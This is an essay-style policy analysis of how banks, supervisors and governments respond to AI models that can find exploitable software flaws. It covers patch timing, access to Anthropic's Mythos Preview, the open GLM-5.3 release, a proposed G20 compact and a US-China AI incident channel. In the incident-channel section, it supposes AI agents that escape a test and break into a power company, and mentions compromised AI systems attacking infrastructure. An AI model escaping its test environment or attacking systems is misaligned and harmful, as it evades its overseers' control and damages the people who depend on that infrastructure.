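How long a bank should test an update depends on where the flaw it fixes is. Suppose an outage would cost the bank $1 million and a break-in $10 million. Installing the update untested carries a 2% chance of an outage, and a day of testing cuts that to 0.5%. Testing therefore lowers the expected cost of an outage from $20,000 to $5,000, a saving of $15,000, but leaves the flaw open for another day. If the flaw is in a system that faces the internet and the chance of a break-in that day is 0.4%, waiting adds an expected $40,000, so the bank should install the update immediately. If the flaw is deep inside the network and the chance is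 0.01%, waiting adds only $1,000, so the bank should test first. The example supports Buch's advice to start with exposed systems, but it also shows why a bank shouldn't install every repair as fast as possible.

As a reason for restraint, Martin adds that by early September nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws, although companies such as Microsoft were issuing many more patches. But Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's parameters only days earlier, so this is weak evidence about what has happened since.

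Supervision can slow defenders too. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, which represents banks, asked the ECB to change its supervisory plans to free up security staff. It also asked supervisors to let banks keep services offline longer while they install repairs. This request is reasonable, even though banks have an interest in lighter supervision, because a bank that risks a penalty for an hour's planned downtime will put off its updates. The ECB partly agreed, postponing its yearly technology questionnaire from September to February and offering to reconsider inspections case by case.

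The work that supervisors demand also creates records that would help an attacker. To inspect a bank's defences, supervisors may ask for network diagrams and the detailed results of simulated break-ins. In July, American supervisors let banks mark such material as highly sensitive, so that examiners can take extra precautions with it (Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026)). They also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). A supervisor keeps files on many banks, so a thief who broke into its systems could learn the weaknesses of all of them.

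### Who gets to use the best model

The Federal Reserve helped summon the banks over Mythos Preview in April, but it still did not have the model three months later. Fed chair Kevin Warsh told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access, both for the Fed and for other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, according to ChinaTechNews. JPMorgan had had the model since April. The Fed runs payment systems that most American banks depend on, so excluding it was hard to justify on security grounds.

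Access was worse abroad. City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos* reported in May that the White House had asked Anthropic not to distribute Mythos Preview more widely, and that Anthropic had agreed. Talks between the EU and Anthropic about access for European banks had stalled by 22 May, according to ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026). Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing in June reached 15 countries, but euro-zone banks still appeared to be excluded in July. Canada's government had access, but the Canadian banks that reporters asked would not say whether they did.

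One security argument for giving few organisations access is that any of them might leak what it finds before suppliers have repaired the flaws. If each has a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200.

An excluded bank loses more when a flaw is in its own software than when it is in shared software. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Windows, Microsoft's repair protects every bank that installs it, but nobody else is likely to look for flaws in a bank's own thirty-year-old program. Frank Elderson of the ECB told euro-zone banks that their lack of access to Mythos did not excuse slow patching, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. He was right about shared software, but patching quickly does not find the flaws in a bank's private code.

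Unequal access has mattered less since August, because any bank can now download GLM-5.3 and check its own code without permission from Anthropic or the US government. But attackers got the model at the same time, so the excluded banks missed the head start that Anthropic's restricted release was meant to give defenders.

Banks can also help one another by sharing information. In April, the Financial Stability Board began collecting what its members knew about Mythos. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said the board would pass this on "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Claims Journal (2026). Anthropic later agreed to brief the board at Bailey's request. But some members are reluctant to discuss their cyber weaknesses there because China is also a member.

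That reluctance makes sense for unrepaired flaws, but much less for other information. A bank that has been attacked can describe the attackers' malware and the addresses they used without revealing where its own defences are weak. It can also report a flaw in shared software directly to the supplier. Leaving Chinese banks out altogether would have a drawback, because they use some of the same software and might be the first to notice an attack on it.

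Sharing the best models also makes banks more dependent on a few American companies. The Next Web reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has compared reliance on a handful of frontier models to the concentration of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits banks that use AI to run their daily business better than those that use it only to look for flaws. In July, OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggested that banks test what happens when an AI system fails, keep manual procedures as a fallback and assess how easily they could switch suppliers. These measures address Laila Khawaja's worry about dependence more directly than the officials' fear of an attack.

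### The Manchester Compact

Agreements are the only guardrail that could make a foreign government give notice, but they are also the hardest to obtain. On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

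Quick reports and outside checks would have helped with GLM-5.3. Z.ai spent two weeks on safety tests and chose its own testing partners. Foreign experts might have had more time to test the model under an agreement that required both measures. But neither would reveal a model that an army built in secret, because its developers would not invite inspectors.

Iran and North Korea don't belong to the G20, but this is less of a gap than it seems because both depend on models that others publish. Most of the strong published models come from China, which is a member.

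The timetable is a bigger problem. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download models comparable to today's best closed ones well before the summit.

The G20's members are also divided over AI oversight and safety, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), although in September all of them, including China and Russia, backed an American call for caution about creating new regulators. The compact could rely on existing agencies, and Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Even so, the members are more likely to agree on principles than on inspections.

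### A line between Washington and Beijing

A direct arrangement between the two countries that build frontier models could be quicker. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026) reports that after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models from non-state actors. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

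Trump and Xi met again in Washington later that week. The White House said they had agreed to establish a channel (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

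Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a channel for serious incidents, and a new model would not count as one. Incidents it might cover include an autonomous system that malfunctions, a model that criminals steal and spread, or a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a defence telephone link. The proposed channel would be faster and more robust, with agreed procedures and technical experts at both ends.

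Each government would have to gain something by telling the truth. Reporting an incident pays if

q × E > K

where q is the chance that the other side would otherwise notice the incident and mistake it for a deliberate attack, E is the cost of the conflict that could follow, and K is the cost of admitting what happened. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape from a test and break into an American power company. American investigators might well trace them to China, and the resulting crisis could cost far more than the embarrassment of a warning. Both q and E are large, so Beijing should report the accident, and Washington should do the same if the agents are American.

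For a secret hacking model, the calculation gives the opposite result. Foreigners would probably not find out about it, so q is close to zero, while K is nearly all of the model's value to the spies who use it. Governments that distrust each other can therefore still use a channel for accidents, but neither has a reason to use it for the announcement that the officials in April wanted.

A government that attacked on purpose could also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident. The victim can test such a claim if the message includes details that help stop the attack, such as which machines the agents control and which passwords they have stolen. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to hand these over, because it would lose its access.

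A promise not to build something is much harder to check. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Inspectors can count missiles, but a finished model fits on a few drives, and someone can copy it in hours. The United States and China plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This could help each country recognise a dangerous model before releasing it, but it would not show either country what the other is hiding.

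Even an honest message is useless if nobody can act on it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders' approval alone produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up. The American agency best suited to this work is CAISI, whose director resigned in July, three months after his appointment.

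A state could promise to give notice before a developer publishes the parameters of a model that can build exploits. This promise would be fairly easy to check, because once the model is public, anyone can test it and see whether the notice came. Beijing could give such notice without exposing its spies' tools, and in return it could get, for example, early word of the flaws that American models find in software that Chinese banks also use. Two months' notice instead of Z.ai's two weeks would give defenders time to take unneeded systems off the internet as well as install urgent updates. It would also give China's intelligence services two months to use the model before foreign defenders could.
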